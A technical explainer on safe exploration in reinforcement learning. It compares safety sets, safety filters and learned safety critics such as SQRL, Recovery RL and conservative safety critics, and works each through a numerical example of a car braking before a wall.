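# Learned safety critics and safety indices for safe exploration in reinforcement learning

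## Why is avoiding forbidden states not enough for safe exploration?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the *agent*, learns to control something by trying actions and observing the results. At each time step, the agent observes a *state*, which describes its situation, and picks an *action*. The world then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that scores how well the step went for the task. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, after which the agent starts again.

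Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall. Its state is two numbers, the distance d to the wall in metres and the closing speed v in metres per second. Its action is how hard to accelerate or brake, and its brakes can slow it by at most a = 4 m/s². It earns reward for parking close to the wall, and more for doing so quickly.

The agent tries to maximise its return, r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …, where the discount factor β, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy, and the value function gives this number for every state. A variant, Q(s, a), gives the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Much of the work on safety uses these methods with danger in place of reward.

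The agent has to estimate its value function from experience, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. In the usual methods, the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally takes a random one. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) point out in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that any such random component carries some chance of an action that does damage.

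### Failures during training

*Safe exploration* means avoiding failures while collecting experience to learn from. A *failure* is a state that the designer labels unacceptable, such as a collision or a fall, and it usually ends the episode. Most of the difficulty comes from having to avoid failures during learning. The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) separates methods whose policy is safe once learning has converged from methods that also keep every intermediate policy safe. A car that crashes four hundred times while learning to park and then never crashes again meets only the first standard.

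This hardly matters in a simulator, which can simply be reset after a crash, but on hardware a crash can break parts and stop learning until a person resets the scene. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that learns to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If it tips the carton over, it learns nothing until somebody wipes up the milk and puts a new carton in. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) argues that waiting for these resets, rather than the speed of data collection, is the bottleneck for many physical tasks.

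A large negative reward for failing cannot prevent the first failure during exploration, because the agent discovers the penalty by incurring it. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, a paper that first appeared in 2005, give two other reasons not to rely on such a penalty. The designer who sets it still does not know how probable failure is under the resulting policy. And in a chemical plant that might explode, it seems wrong to combine human lives and the plant's yield in a single reward.

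### The car that has not crashed yet

Suppose the car's computer picks an action every 0.1 seconds, and we forbid failure states by blocking any action that would make the car hit the wall within the next step. At 4 m/s, a coasting car covers 0.4 m per step, so the rule lets it coast until it is within 0.4 m of the wall.

An agent that reacts only when it reaches a forbidden state reacts much too late. Suppose a car is d metres from a wall and moving towards it at speed v, with a maximum braking deceleration of a. Full braking takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the car travels v²/(2a) metres before it stops. It can avoid a crash if this distance is at most d, counting a stop with the bumper just touching the wall as safe. With a = 4 m/s², a car moving at 4 m/s needs 2 m to stop. If it is only 1 m from the wall, it has not hit anything yet, but even with full braking it will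 hit the wall about 0.3 seconds later at about 2.8 m/s. Gentler braking would make the collision worse.

A *doomed state* is not yet a failure, but no sequence of actions from it can avoid one. In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) give the example of a drone flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it, and they warn against confusing states that break no constraint with states that are safe. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action that violates no constraint now can lead to a state where disaster is unavoidable.

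The agent should stay inside a *safe set*, a set of states from which suitable actions can avoid failure forever. Hsu and colleagues require that the set contain no failure state and that, from every state in it, some action lead to a state that is also in it. Control theorists call the second property control invariance. For the car, the states with v²/(2a) ≤ d form such a set. Each metre of full braking uses up a metre of distance but also shortens the remaining stopping distance by a metre, so a car that starts with enough room keeps enough room. The set of all states in which the car has not crashed fails the second condition, because it includes states such as 1 m and 4 m/s, from which the car cannot avoid crashing.

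A safe set is easy to find if its size doesn't matter. A parked car that never moves is safe, but Hsu and colleagues note that customers might return such a robot. The more useful set is the *maximal* safe set, which contains every state from which safety is still possible. A smaller set limits what the agent can learn. If the designer counts on only 2 m/s² of braking, a car moving at 4 m/s has to stay 4 m away, and the agent never learns what happens between 2 m and 4 m at that speed, even though it could have stayed safe there.

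A *safety filter* uses the set to decide which actions reach the motors. It checks the actions proposed by the *task policy*, which is trained to earn the task reward. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, divide the filter into a monitor that judges the proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system in the safe set, and a scheme for switching or correcting when the monitor rejects an action. Suppose the car is at d = 2.5 m, moving at 4 m/s, and the task policy proposes to coast. One step later d would be 2.1 m, which is more than the 2 m the car needs to stop, so the filter allows it. The task policy then proposes to coast again. That would leave only 1.7 m, so the filter brakes instead. After that step the car is at 1.72 m, moving at 3.6 m/s, and needs 1.62 m to stop, so it still has 10 cm to spare.

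Hsu and colleagues show that, given the maximal safe set, a filter can replace only the actions that would take the system straight out of the set, and the best task policy used with that filter performs as well as the best policy that meets the safety requirement without a filter. The learner can then try any action while the filter keeps the system safe. This depends on the set being correct. On a wet road where the brakes can decelerate the car at only 2 m/s², the same filter would let the car enter states from which failure is unavoidable.

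### What a safety function has to summarise

The monitor uses a single number for each state, or for each state and action. This number has to summarise the future, so the distance to the wall is not enough. At d = 1 m, the car is safe at 2 m/s because it needs only half a metre to stop, but at 4 m/s it cannot stop in time. *Safety function* here means any function that scores danger in this way. Researchers have settled on a few kinds, which express different facts about the future.

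One choice is the probability of failure. Geibel and Wysotzki define the risk of a state under a policy as the probability that the agent, starting there and following the policy, ever enters an error state (their term for a failure). The risk therefore depends on the policy. With the car at 2.5 m and 4 m/s, it is 0 for a policy that always brakes fully and 1 for a policy that always coasts, while at 1 m it is 1 for every policy. A *safety critic* is a learned function of state and action that estimates a discounted version of this probability, in which a failure k steps away counts γᵏ, where γ is the safety discount, again between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a crash that is certain to happen in three steps scores about 0.73. The score is therefore not quite a probability, which matters when setting the *risk threshold* ε, the score above which the filter rejects an action.

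The *margin value* measures safety as a distance instead of a probability. Wang and colleagues define it as the smallest distance to failure along the whole future trajectory, when actions are chosen to make that smallest distance as large as possible. For the car, it is d − v²/(2a), the room left over after the hardest possible stop. At 4 m/s, the value is 0.5 m when the obstacle is 2.5 m away and −1 m when it is 1 m away, meaning the car is 1 m short of the road it needs to stop. A state is safe if its value is zero or more. Because the definition assumes the best available actions, a poor task policy does not make a state look worse than it is. In an example from *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026), a car in front of an obstacle monitors much the same quantity and blends in braking when it gets small.

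A *safety index* serves more as a rule for the controller than as a forecast. It is a function of the state that is zero or less where the system is safe, and the controller must reduce it whenever it is positive. Such an index is hard to design because some action must be able to reduce it. If the index is −d plus a fixed clearance, its rate of change is v however hard the car is braking at that instant, so the formula must include speed. If the index is v²/(2a) − d with the full a = 4, a positive value means that the car can no longer stop before the wall, and full braking only holds the index constant. If the designer instead assumes braking at 3 m/s², the index becomes v²/6 − d. At 2.5 m and 4 m/s this index is about 0.17, and full braking at 4 m/s² brings it back to zero by the time the car is 2 m from the wall. The controller can reduce this index because the car can brake harder than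 the index assumes. Zhao and colleagues discuss functions of this kind as energy functions, and control barrier functions are closely related but use the opposite sign.

Each kind can come from a model or from data. Someone who knows the equations of motion can write an index by hand, as above, or compute the margin value with a method such as Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, and someone who knows the transition probabilities can compute the risk. Someone who knows neither can record what the system does and fit a neural network to the data. Wang and colleagues compare ways of obtaining margin values and barrier functions, and find that the choice depends mostly on whether the dynamics are available as a formula and how many variables the state has. The car has two variables and a one-line formula, while a robot that sees its state as a camera image has thousands of variables and no formula.

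### Work before 2020

Geibel and Wysotzki introduced the idea of a separate value function for risk. If the agent receives a cost of 1 when it enters an error state and 0 otherwise, the expected undiscounted total cost equals the probability of failing. Their algorithm learns this function alongside the ordinary value function by Q-learning, a standard way of estimating Q from observed transitions, and looks for the highest-value policy whose risk stays below a user-set limit. They tested it on a grid of 36 squares with error states along two edges, where moves go in the wrong direction 21 per cent of the time. With a limit of 0.13, the highest-value policy was too risky from two of the non-error squares, while the policy their algorithm found stayed within the limit from all of them.

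That result concerns the final policy, and the learner had to enter error states to find it. Hans and colleagues, most of them at Siemens, wanted to tune gas turbines that were in use, and they raised the same objection to earlier risk-sensitive methods. By their account, those methods either assume known dynamics or tolerate undesirable states during exploration. Hans and colleagues call a state "supercritical" if failure from it is unavoidable, and their test problem, a simplified turbine simulation, contains many such states.

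The danger there is "humming" in the combustion chamber. At each step the humming grows or shrinks by a factor of twice the fuel setting, and the controller can change that setting by at most 0.05 per step. With a fuel setting of 0.95 and a humming level of 0.6, the simulation's equations give a reward of 3.60, close to the simulation's maximum. But even if the controller then cuts the fuel as fast as it can, the humming grows sixteenfold and passes the damage limit on the seventh step. Cutting more slowly makes it grow further. An agent that judged safety by its current reward would seek out states like this.

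Their solution has two parts that most later filters share, a safety function and a backup policy. The safety function estimates the lowest reward that would ever follow if the agent took a given action and the backup policy then took over. This worst-case estimate is a forerunner of the margin value. The backup policy returns the system to a known region. In both experiments, exploration caused no damage and gathered enough data to find a policy as good as the optimal one. These results are encouraging, but the turbine had two state variables and no randomness, exploration began in a safe state, and the backup policy came either from an existing safe controller or from 324 transitions recorded from a teacher. In the run with the teacher, the backup policy was not as safe as it could have been, so the agent rejected actions too early and explored a smaller area. *Backup-Based Safety Filters*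 (2026) compares three current designs built on the same idea, and *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train an extra backup policy that enlarges the safe set.

Eysenbach and colleagues' agent does not need an existing controller because it learns two policies together, a forward policy for the task and a reset policy that returns to the starting state. Before taking an action chosen by the forward policy, the agent checks the reset policy's Q value for that action. If the value is below a threshold, the reset policy takes over. When the reset reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the Q value is the probability of getting back, so states the agent cannot return from have low values. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78 per cent without slowing learning. On a simulated pushing task,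 the method reached the same reward as ordinary training with half the manual resets, and with a simulated cheetah running on a cliff it needed about a tenth as many.

Returning to the start is a stricter requirement than not crashing, and Thananjeyan and colleagues consider it often impractical. In Recovery RL, the second policy moves toward nearby safe states instead. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) presents SQRL, which has no second policy and trains a critic to predict failure directly.

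Eysenbach and colleagues tested *Leave no Trace* only in simulation, where resets take no effort. They acknowledge that the method would be harder to use elsewhere, because the agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or one like it, and needed a manual reset. For example, if a car has never hit the wall, its data can't show that being 1 m from the wall is more dangerous at 4 m/s than at 2 m/s.

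## How is a safety critic learned from failures?

At each step the agent can record the state, the action, the next state and a label, which is 1 if the state is a failure and 0 otherwise. A car that can no longer avoid a wall is still labelled 0 until it hits the wall. Failures are also rare in the data. In one of Recovery RL's simulated tasks, where a robot arm has to lift a block without toppling its neighbours, only 363 of 20,000 recorded steps contain a failure. Training has to turn these few labels into a score that is already high some time before a failure.

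A safety critic has to take later time steps into account, but a classifier that predicts the label would evaluate only a single step, as Srinivasan and colleagues point out. SQRL and Recovery RL both account for later steps by using the same recursion to pass the label backwards in time.

### The recursion

Let I(s) be 1 if s is a failure state and 0 otherwise. The discounted probability of failure is then the expected value of

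I(s₀) + γI(s₁) + γ²I(s₂) + …

where s₀ is the current state and s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow. The episode ends at the first failure, so at most one of these terms is not zero. If s₀ is itself a failure, the sum is 1. Otherwise the first term is 0 and all the others share a factor γ. Taking that factor out leaves γ × (I(s₁) + γI(s₂) + …), and the sum in brackets is the same score one step later. This gives

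Q(s, a) = 1 if s is a failure state,

Q(s, a) = γ · E[Q(s′, a′)] otherwise.

Here E is the average over the possible next states s′ and the actions a′ the policy might take there. The task critic's recursion is similar but adds a reward at every step. The safety critic's recursion stops at the first failure, so its score lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose γ is 0.7 and the car coasts toward a wall at 4 m/s from 2.3 m away, covering 0.4 m per step. It hits the wall during the sixth step. The crash scores 1, coasting at 0.3 m scores 0.7, coasting at 0.7 m scores 0.49, and the scores keep shrinking with distance, to 0.17 at 1.9 m and 0.12 at 2.3 m. Each score before the crash depends only on the score at the next step, so the critic can learn from single steps in any order. If one episode contains the step from 2.3 m to 1.9 m and another contains the coast from 1.9 m into the wall, the critic can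 combine them to learn the score at 2.3 m.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also considered a simpler critic that scores only states, but it would start recovery only after the agent had reached a bad state. A critic that scores states and actions together can reject the action that leads there. In their plots for simulated navigation tasks, the critic rates moving down as riskier than moving up at points directly above a wall.

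### Fitting a network

A car's distance and speed vary continuously, so no table can hold a score for every state. Both methods use a neural network instead and adjust its weights to reduce the squared error

(Q(s, a) − y)², where y = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · Q̄(s′, a′).

The target y is the right-hand side of the recursion, computed for one recorded step. Squared error suits this purpose because the average of the targets minimises it. If an action leads straight to a crash in three of ten recorded cases and to perfect safety in the other seven, the targets are 0.7 three times and 0 seven times. The best fit is 0.21, which is γ (here 0.7) times the observed failure rate.

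The bar over Q in the target marks a second network, the *target network*, which is a delayed copy of the one we are training. Both methods compute the target with this copy because, if the main network supplied its own targets, every update would move the target as well as the estimate, and errors could grow from one update to the next. In Recovery RL, the copy moves 0.5 per cent of the way towards the main network after each update, or 0.02 per cent in tasks where a robot arm handles objects. The delay also means that a crash takes longer to affect the estimates for the states that came before it.

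An ordinary network can output any number, including −0.2 or 1.3, which make no sense as discounted probabilities. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore pass the output x through a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which keeps it between 0 and 1. They also train two copies of the safety critic and use the higher score. For the task critic, they use the lower estimate. An agent searches for actions with high task value and low danger, so it tends to find those whose task value the network overestimates or whose danger it underestimates. If one safety critic gives 0.06 and the other 0.13, a filter with a threshold of 0.1 uses the 0.13 and rejects the action. Using the higher score only helps where the two critics disagree, and they can easily be wrong in the same direction because they learn from the same data.

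### How γ and ε limit the look-ahead

A failure that is certain to happen n steps later scores γⁿ, so the filter rejects the action only if γⁿ > ε, or equivalently if n < ln ε / ln γ. Srinivasan and colleagues used γ = 0.7 and ε = 0.1 by default. With these values, the filter rejects an action if failure is certain in six steps (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.118) but not if it is certain in seven (0.7⁷ ≈ 0.082). The table gives the same calculation for other published settings. Its Recovery RL rows are for the version whose recovery policy does not use a learned model of the dynamics.

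| Method and task | γ | ε | Last score above ε | Steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQRL, default | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.118 | 6 |
| SQRL, navigation between lava pits | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.116 | 5 |
| Recovery RL, Maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.250 | 2 |
| Recovery RL, Navigation 2 | 0.65 | 0.2 | 0.275 | 3 |
| Recovery RL, Object Extraction | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.316 | 4 |
| Recovery RL, Navigation 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.328 | 5 |
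| Recovery RL, Object Extraction with a moving obstacle | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.377 | 6 |

Six steps are 0.6 seconds, which is too short for the car. Suppose it is 1.9 m from the wall at 4 m/s, which is 10 cm too close to stop. Under full braking, it hits the wall after 0.78 seconds, during the eighth step, at about 0.9 m/s. Full braking scores 0.7⁸, or 0.058, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so it is accepted despite the crash.

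That does little harm in itself, since the car can do nothing better than brake. The harm comes one step earlier, at 2.3 m, where the car is still safe but coasting would take it to 1.9 m. If it then brakes fully, it crashes in the ninth step, so coasting scores 0.7⁹, or 0.040. The filter therefore allows coasting, which makes the crash unavoidable. More data would not help, because 0.040 is the correct score.

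When the car coasts at 4 m/s into a doomed state, full braking can delay the crash until the tenth step after that, so the critic has to predict failures up to eleven steps away. With γ = 0.7, this requires ε below 0.7¹¹, which is about 0.02. With ε = 0.1, it requires γ above about 0.81. At 8 m/s the failure can be 21 steps away, and the same ε requires γ of about 0.9. Values of γ and ε that work at one speed can therefore fail at a higher one.

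Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) turn this into a rule in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*. They call doomed states dead-ends, and they assume that the dynamics are deterministic and that any path from a dead-end reaches failure within H steps. Given a correct critic, the threshold ε = γᴴ then keeps the agent out of dead-ends. They label the step that causes the failure instead of the failure state, so all their powers of γ are one lower than in SQRL. For the car, H is 10, so the threshold is 0.7¹⁰, which is the same limit as 0.7¹¹ in SQRL's convention.

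The short look-ahead in some of Recovery RL's tasks is less risky than it seems. In Navigation 1 and Navigation 2, the action sets the agent's velocity directly, apart from some noise and drag. The agent has almost no momentum, so it can turn away from an obstacle at the next step. Unlike a car, it has hardly any states from which it can't avoid a later failure.

The score also mixes how likely a failure is with how soon it will come. A certain crash eight steps away scores 0.058, and so does an 8 per cent chance of crashing at the next step with no danger afterwards. No threshold can treat the two differently, even though the car in the second case will most likely be fine.

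### What goes wrong when γ is large

A larger γ can give earlier warning. Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted their pretrained critic for several values of γ and found that the score rises more gradually towards an obstacle as γ grows. But when γ is too large, high scores spread across the whole space, and the critic no longer separates safe states from unsafe ones.

For example, suppose the policy has a 2 per cent chance of failing at each step, wherever the agent is. Its score V satisfies V = γ(0.02 + 0.98V), so V = 0.02γ/(1 − 0.98γ). This gives 0.045 for γ = 0.7, 0.15 for γ = 0.9 and 0.66 for γ = 0.99. If ε is 0.1, a filter with γ = 0.7 allows every action and a filter with γ = 0.9 allows none, although the danger at each step is the same. At γ = 1 the score is 1, because this policy is certain to fail eventually.

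The network's own errors spread in the same way. If each fit overestimates the score by e, that error enters the target for the previous step, and the total error can reach e/(1 − γ), which is about 3.3e for γ = 0.7 and 100e for γ = 0.99.

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) nevertheless uses γ = 0.99, the usual value for task rewards, but with a far lower threshold. The threshold is 1 − γ times the difference between the permitted failure rate and the rate in the previous round of training. With a permitted rate of 3 per cent and no failures in the previous round, it is 0.0003. By the arithmetic above, a certain failure exceeds that threshold from up to 807 steps away, which is longer than the paper's 500-step episodes. The look-ahead is therefore long enough, but the critic may not be precise enough, because an error of 0.001 can put a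 perfectly safe action over the threshold.

There is no formula for choosing γ and ε in advance when the system's dynamics are unknown. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned them for each task to maximise the ratio of successes to failures. Srinivasan and colleagues tuned them during pretraining, when failures are tolerable, because testing bad values on the real task would be unsafe.

### Whose future does the critic predict?

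Like the undiscounted risk, the score depends on the policy that the agent follows afterwards. If the car at 2.3 m and 4 m/s coasts now and keeps coasting, it crashes in the sixth step, and the score is 0.118. If it coasts now and brakes fully afterwards, the score is 0.040. With ε = 0.1, the filter rejects coasting in the first case and allows it in the second. The first score happens to lead to the right decision here, because the assumption of bad driving afterwards makes up for the short look-ahead.

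In other states, a pessimistic critic rules out safe actions. At 0.55 m from the wall and 1 m/s, the car needs only 12.5 cm to stop. A critic based on the car coasting forever again predicts a crash in the sixth step, which rules out coasting, while a critic based on the car braking gives a score of 0. The pessimistic critic therefore makes it harder for the car to learn to park close to the wall.

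Srinivasan and colleagues wanted to avoid this. Their task policy learns from everything the agent has done, including the random actions at the start of training. If the safety critic learned from the same data, it could rate even a cautious action as dangerous because reckless ones often followed it. They therefore define the critic's score for the masked policy, which is the task policy without the actions that the critic rejects. This definition is circular because the critic determines the mask, which in turn determines what the critic should predict, so the two have to improve together.

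The critic trains on a small, separate store of recent episodes from the masked policy. During pretraining, the agent also favours actions that score just below ε, so much of the data comes from near the boundary. In tests with a simulated four-legged robot, updating the critic this way led to fewer falls on average during pretraining and a higher reward on the later task. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the higher reward to a less pessimistic critic.

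SQRL's code follows the definition except that it draws the next action a′ in the target from the unmasked policy. The stated reason is that the critic is too pessimistic early in training and would reject most of the safe actions. But the mask removes the highest-scoring actions, so the average over all actions is at least as high as the average over those that pass. Sampling from the unmasked policy therefore makes the targets more pessimistic, if anything, and the trained critic does not quite predict the masked policy's future failures.

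In Recovery RL, the task policy acts when its proposed action passes the safety filter, and the recovery policy acts otherwise. Thananjeyan and colleagues train the critic on this combined behavior to predict its risk of failure, because the task policy never controls the robot without the filter. As the recovery policy improves, the predicted risk should fall and more of the task policy's proposed actions should pass.

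Zhang and colleagues object that Recovery RL's critic is too cautious. They compare it to a learner driver who has left a narrow road several times, concludes that narrow roads are dangerous, and so never gets the practice that would show otherwise. They say the critic evaluates only the task policy, which has learned nothing by the end of pretraining. The Recovery RL paper instead describes the critic as evaluating the mixture of the task and recovery policies. The objection still partly applies, because the task policy chooses every action that passes the critic's check, and an unskilled policy will move towards danger more often than a skilled one.

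### The dead-end method

Zhang and colleagues have the critic predict the future of the recovery policy alone, which they train to pick the action with the lowest score. The recursion becomes

Q(s, a) = γ · E[min Q(s′, a′)],

where the minimum is over all next actions, and failure states still score 1. The score is now the danger that remains after action a if the agent does everything it can to stay safe from then on. It can't be higher than the score for any other policy, so at the same threshold the filter allows at least as many actions.

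This also eases the dilemma about γ. Without randomness, a safe state always has some action that keeps the agent safe forever, so its lowest score is exactly 0 whatever γ is. For the car, coasting into a doomed state at 4 m/s scores at least 0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02 when γ is 0.7, and at least 0.99¹¹ ≈ 0.90 when γ is 0.99. A larger γ therefore widens the gap between safe and doomed states, and any threshold in that gap separates them. In one of their comparisons, Zhang and colleagues set ε as high as 0.7. The argument holds only if the critic is accurate, and the errors described above still accumulate faster when γ is large.

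Taking a minimum over a network's outputs is also risky because the network's scores for actions missing from the recorded data are guesses. The minimum picks out guesses that are too low, and the recursion carries the error back to earlier states. Zhang and colleagues avoid looking up such actions by using *expectile regression*, which fits a second network V(s) to the scores of recorded actions only and penalises errors on one side more heavily than on the other. If a state's data contain two actions that score 0.1 and 0.5, ordinary squared error gives V = 0.3. If errors count nine times as much when V is above an action's score as when it is below, V is 0.14, close to the score of the safest recorded action. They still let the recovery policy try actions missing from the data, because an unknown action is the better choice in a state where every recorded action leads to failure.

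The cleanest test keeps the task policy fixed and changes only the filter. Zhang and colleagues took policies that soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, had trained without any safety measures, and ran each for 500 test episodes with each filter. In a task where a simulated robot has to reach a goal and stay out of hazard zones, the Recovery RL filter replaced 55 per cent of the actions, and the robot earned a reward of 5.5 with a violation rate of 11.6 per cent. The dead-end filter replaced 28 per cent, the reward was 10.6, and no episode failed. In a simpler task, the dead-end filter again interfered much less and the reward was 18.8 instead of 1.9, but the violation rate was 3.2 per cent instead of 0.4. Predicting the safest future makes the filter less intrusive, but not always safer. The two filters also differ in how their critics learn from the data, so the evaluated policy can't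 explain all of the difference.

### Raising the score of untried actions

The squared error covers only the states and actions in the data. Suppose the car has always braked near the wall. All the recorded scores there are 0, and the network may well give coasting a 0 too, because the data contain no examples of coasting near the wall. A filter that relies on this critic would then let the car coast.

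Bharadhwaj and colleagues change the training objective so that the critic errs towards danger. They adapt conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from recorded data that deliberately underestimates task value, and reverse its sign so that it overestimates the probability of failure. The critic minimises

α · ( −E[Q(s, a) for actions of the current policy] + E[Q(s, a) for recorded actions] ) + ½ · E[(Q(s, a) − y)²],

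where all the states come from the recorded data and α sets the strength of the correction.

The first term has a minus sign, so it shrinks as Q rises, and training therefore raises the scores of actions the current policy would take. The second term lowers the scores of actions in the data. Where the policy's actions match those in the data, these two terms cancel out. The third term is the usual squared error, which pulls the scores of recorded actions towards their targets.

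To see the combined effect, suppose a table stores a separate score for every state and action. Let π be how often the current policy takes an action in some state and b how often the data contain it there. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

Q = y + α(π/b − 1).

Suppose α is 0.05, the policy coasts 60 per cent of the time and brakes 40 per cent, and the data contain 30 per cent coasting and 70 per cent braking. The score for coasting ends up 0.05 above its target and the score for braking 0.02 below it. Averaged over the policy's actions, the scores are about 0.02 too high. If the policy takes an action that is missing from the data, b is zero, and the first term raises that action's score unopposed until it reaches the cap of 1 that Bharadhwaj and colleagues impose. In a real network, the scores of similar actions move together, which weakens the effect.

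The overestimate holds on average over the policy's actions but not for every action. In the calculation, the score for braking came out slightly too low. The extra terms also use only recorded states, so they do not directly affect scores in states unlike any the agent has visited. They raise the score of an unfamiliar action whether or not it is dangerous. If α is too large, hardly any action passes the filter. Bharadhwaj and colleagues warn of this, but in their experiments values of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 performed almost equally well, so performance does not seem very sensitive to α.

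The most similar method they compare against is a safety critic that accounts for uncertainty by using an ensemble of 20 networks. Both kinds of critic eventually brought the failure rate close to zero, but the conservative one did so much earlier in training. Even with the permitted failure rate set to zero, agents trained with the conservative critic still failed quite a few times at the start, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute to the critic's large errors before it had learned enough.

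## How does a safety critic restrict exploration?

A safety critic only scores actions, so a method needs another way to choose a replacement when an action's score is too high. SQRL and *Conservative Safety Critics* draw more actions from the task policy, while Recovery RL switches to a second policy trained only for safety.

This choice matters even if the critic is perfect. Suppose the car is 2.1 m from the wall at 4 m/s. To stay in the safe set, it has to brake at about 3 m/s² or harder during the next step. Policies for this kind of task usually give a probability distribution over actions, from which the agent samples one. If that is a normal distribution centred on coasting, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², only about one sampled action in 740 brakes hard enough.

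### Masking the task policy

SQRL has two training phases. During pretraining, the agent learns a task policy and a safety critic on an easier or safer task where failures are tolerable, for instance in a simulator or with a robot that moves slowly. During fine-tuning, it starts from that policy and learns the target task, which has the same definition of failure but a different reward and possibly slightly different dynamics. The published fine-tuning algorithm updates the policy but not the critic, so a car that pretrained on a dry road would still use its dry-road safety scores on a wet road.

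At each step of fine-tuning, the agent draws several actions from the task policy and discards those that score above ε. It picks one of the rest at random, favouring actions that the policy makes more probable. If every action scores above ε, the agent takes the one with the lowest score. Srinivasan and colleagues observed that these fallback actions typically steadied the robot but limited the reward it could earn in the rest of the episode.

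Masking can only choose among the actions drawn. If a share p of the policy's actions would pass, the chance that none of k draws passes is (1 − p)ᵏ. For the car at 2.1 m, even 100 draws include a safe action only about 13 per cent of the time. When none is safe, the agent uses the hardest braking it drew, about 2.5 m/s² on average. The car is then about 4.5 cm short of the distance it needs to stop, and it hits the wall at 0.6 m/s even if it brakes fully from then on.

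Srinivasan and colleagues' proof that masking keeps the agent safe assumes that the policy gives every action a nonzero probability. The bell curve meets this assumption, but it gives full braking such a small probability that the agent is unlikely to draw it in a limited number of tries.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

SQRL therefore also trains the task policy to propose safer actions. It adds a term to the quantity that the policy maximises:

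task objective + ν · (ε − Q(s, a)).

Q is the safety critic's score for an action drawn from the policy before masking, and ν is a weight of zero or more. This is a *Lagrangian penalty*, a standard way to enforce a limit by adding a weighted penalty to the objective. Training raises ν when the policy's average score is above the limit ε and lowers it when the average is below, so the penalty for danger grows until the policy meets the limit.

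Suppose the penalty moves the centre of the car's bell curve from coasting to braking at 2 m/s². Each draw then has about a 16 per cent chance of braking hard enough, and the chance that at least one of ten draws does so is 82 per cent.

The penalty can't replace the mask, because it limits only the average score. If one action in twenty takes the car straight into the wall and the others are perfectly safe, the average is 0.035 with γ = 0.7, well below a limit of 0.1, so the penalty does nothing to discourage the crash. The mask rejects that one action and allows the other nineteen. It also works from the first step of fine-tuning, whereas ν takes time to rise.

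### A threshold that follows the failure rate

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also draw again from the task policy when the critic rejects an action, up to 100 times, and then fall back on the lowest score. Their threshold moves with the gap between the permitted failure rate χ and the failure rate F in the previous round of training:

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − F).

With γ = 0.99 and χ = 0.03, if 2 per cent of episodes fail in one round, the threshold for the next round is 0.0001, and if 3 per cent fail, it is 0. If more than 3 per cent fail, the threshold is negative. Since a probability cannot be negative, an accurate critic then rejects every action and the agent always takes the fallback.

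The formula comes from an estimate of how the failure rate changes when the policy does. The *advantage* of an action is how much its score exceeds the old policy's average score in the same state. The new failure rate is roughly the old rate, F, plus 1/(1 − γ) times the average advantage of the new policy's actions. This total stays below χ if the average advantage is below (1 − γ)(χ − F). Because the old policy's average score is never negative, an action's advantage can't exceed its score. Keeping the score below the same limit is therefore enough, though stricter than necessary.

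This estimate is good only if the new policy resembles the old one, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues limit how far each update can move the policy. They also use a Lagrangian penalty, as SQRL does.

In the first round there is no previous failure rate, so the algorithm sets F equal to χ, which makes the threshold 0. This threshold is strict, but the critic has learned almost nothing at this point, so the action it scores lowest out of 100 may be no safer than any other.

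The paper describes the drawing procedure in two ways. In the algorithm, the agent executes the first action it draws that scores below the threshold. In the description of the practical version, the agent compares up to 100 draws and executes the lowest-scoring action that passes, or the lowest-scoring action overall if none passes. If the agent always makes all 100 draws, the threshold has no effect on its choice, because it executes the lowest-scoring action either way. It would also explore less than an agent following the first procedure, which can execute any action below the threshold.

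### A separate recovery policy

When the critic rejects an action, Recovery RL hands control to the recovery policy instead of drawing another action. The recovery policy is trained only to keep the danger score low, so it can learn to brake at the full 4 m/s² even if the task policy almost never brakes.

The task policy gets control back as soon as one of its proposals passes the filter. Suppose the car is 2.3 m from the wall at 4 m/s, the task policy always proposes coasting, and the filter rejects exactly the actions that lead to doomed states. The recovery policy brakes fully for three steps, after which the car is 1.28 m from the wall at 2.8 m/s. Coasting for the next step would leave 1 m, and the car needs 0.98 m to stop, so the filter allows the task policy's proposal.

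Thananjeyan and colleagues built two kinds of recovery policy. The model-free kind is a neural network that takes the state and outputs one action. Training adjusts its weights to lower the critic's score for that action.

The model-based kind learns to predict the next state and uses the predictions to plan. In tasks without images, the planner generates 400 sequences of actions, adds up the critic's scores along each predicted path and keeps the 40 sequences with the lowest totals. It then generates new sequences similar to those and repeats the process, for five rounds in total. The agent executes only the first action of the result and plans again if the filter rejects the next proposal too. The planner looks 5 steps ahead in the two simplest navigation tasks and 15 in the maze and block-lifting tasks. For camera images, the model predicts in a compressed representation of the image.

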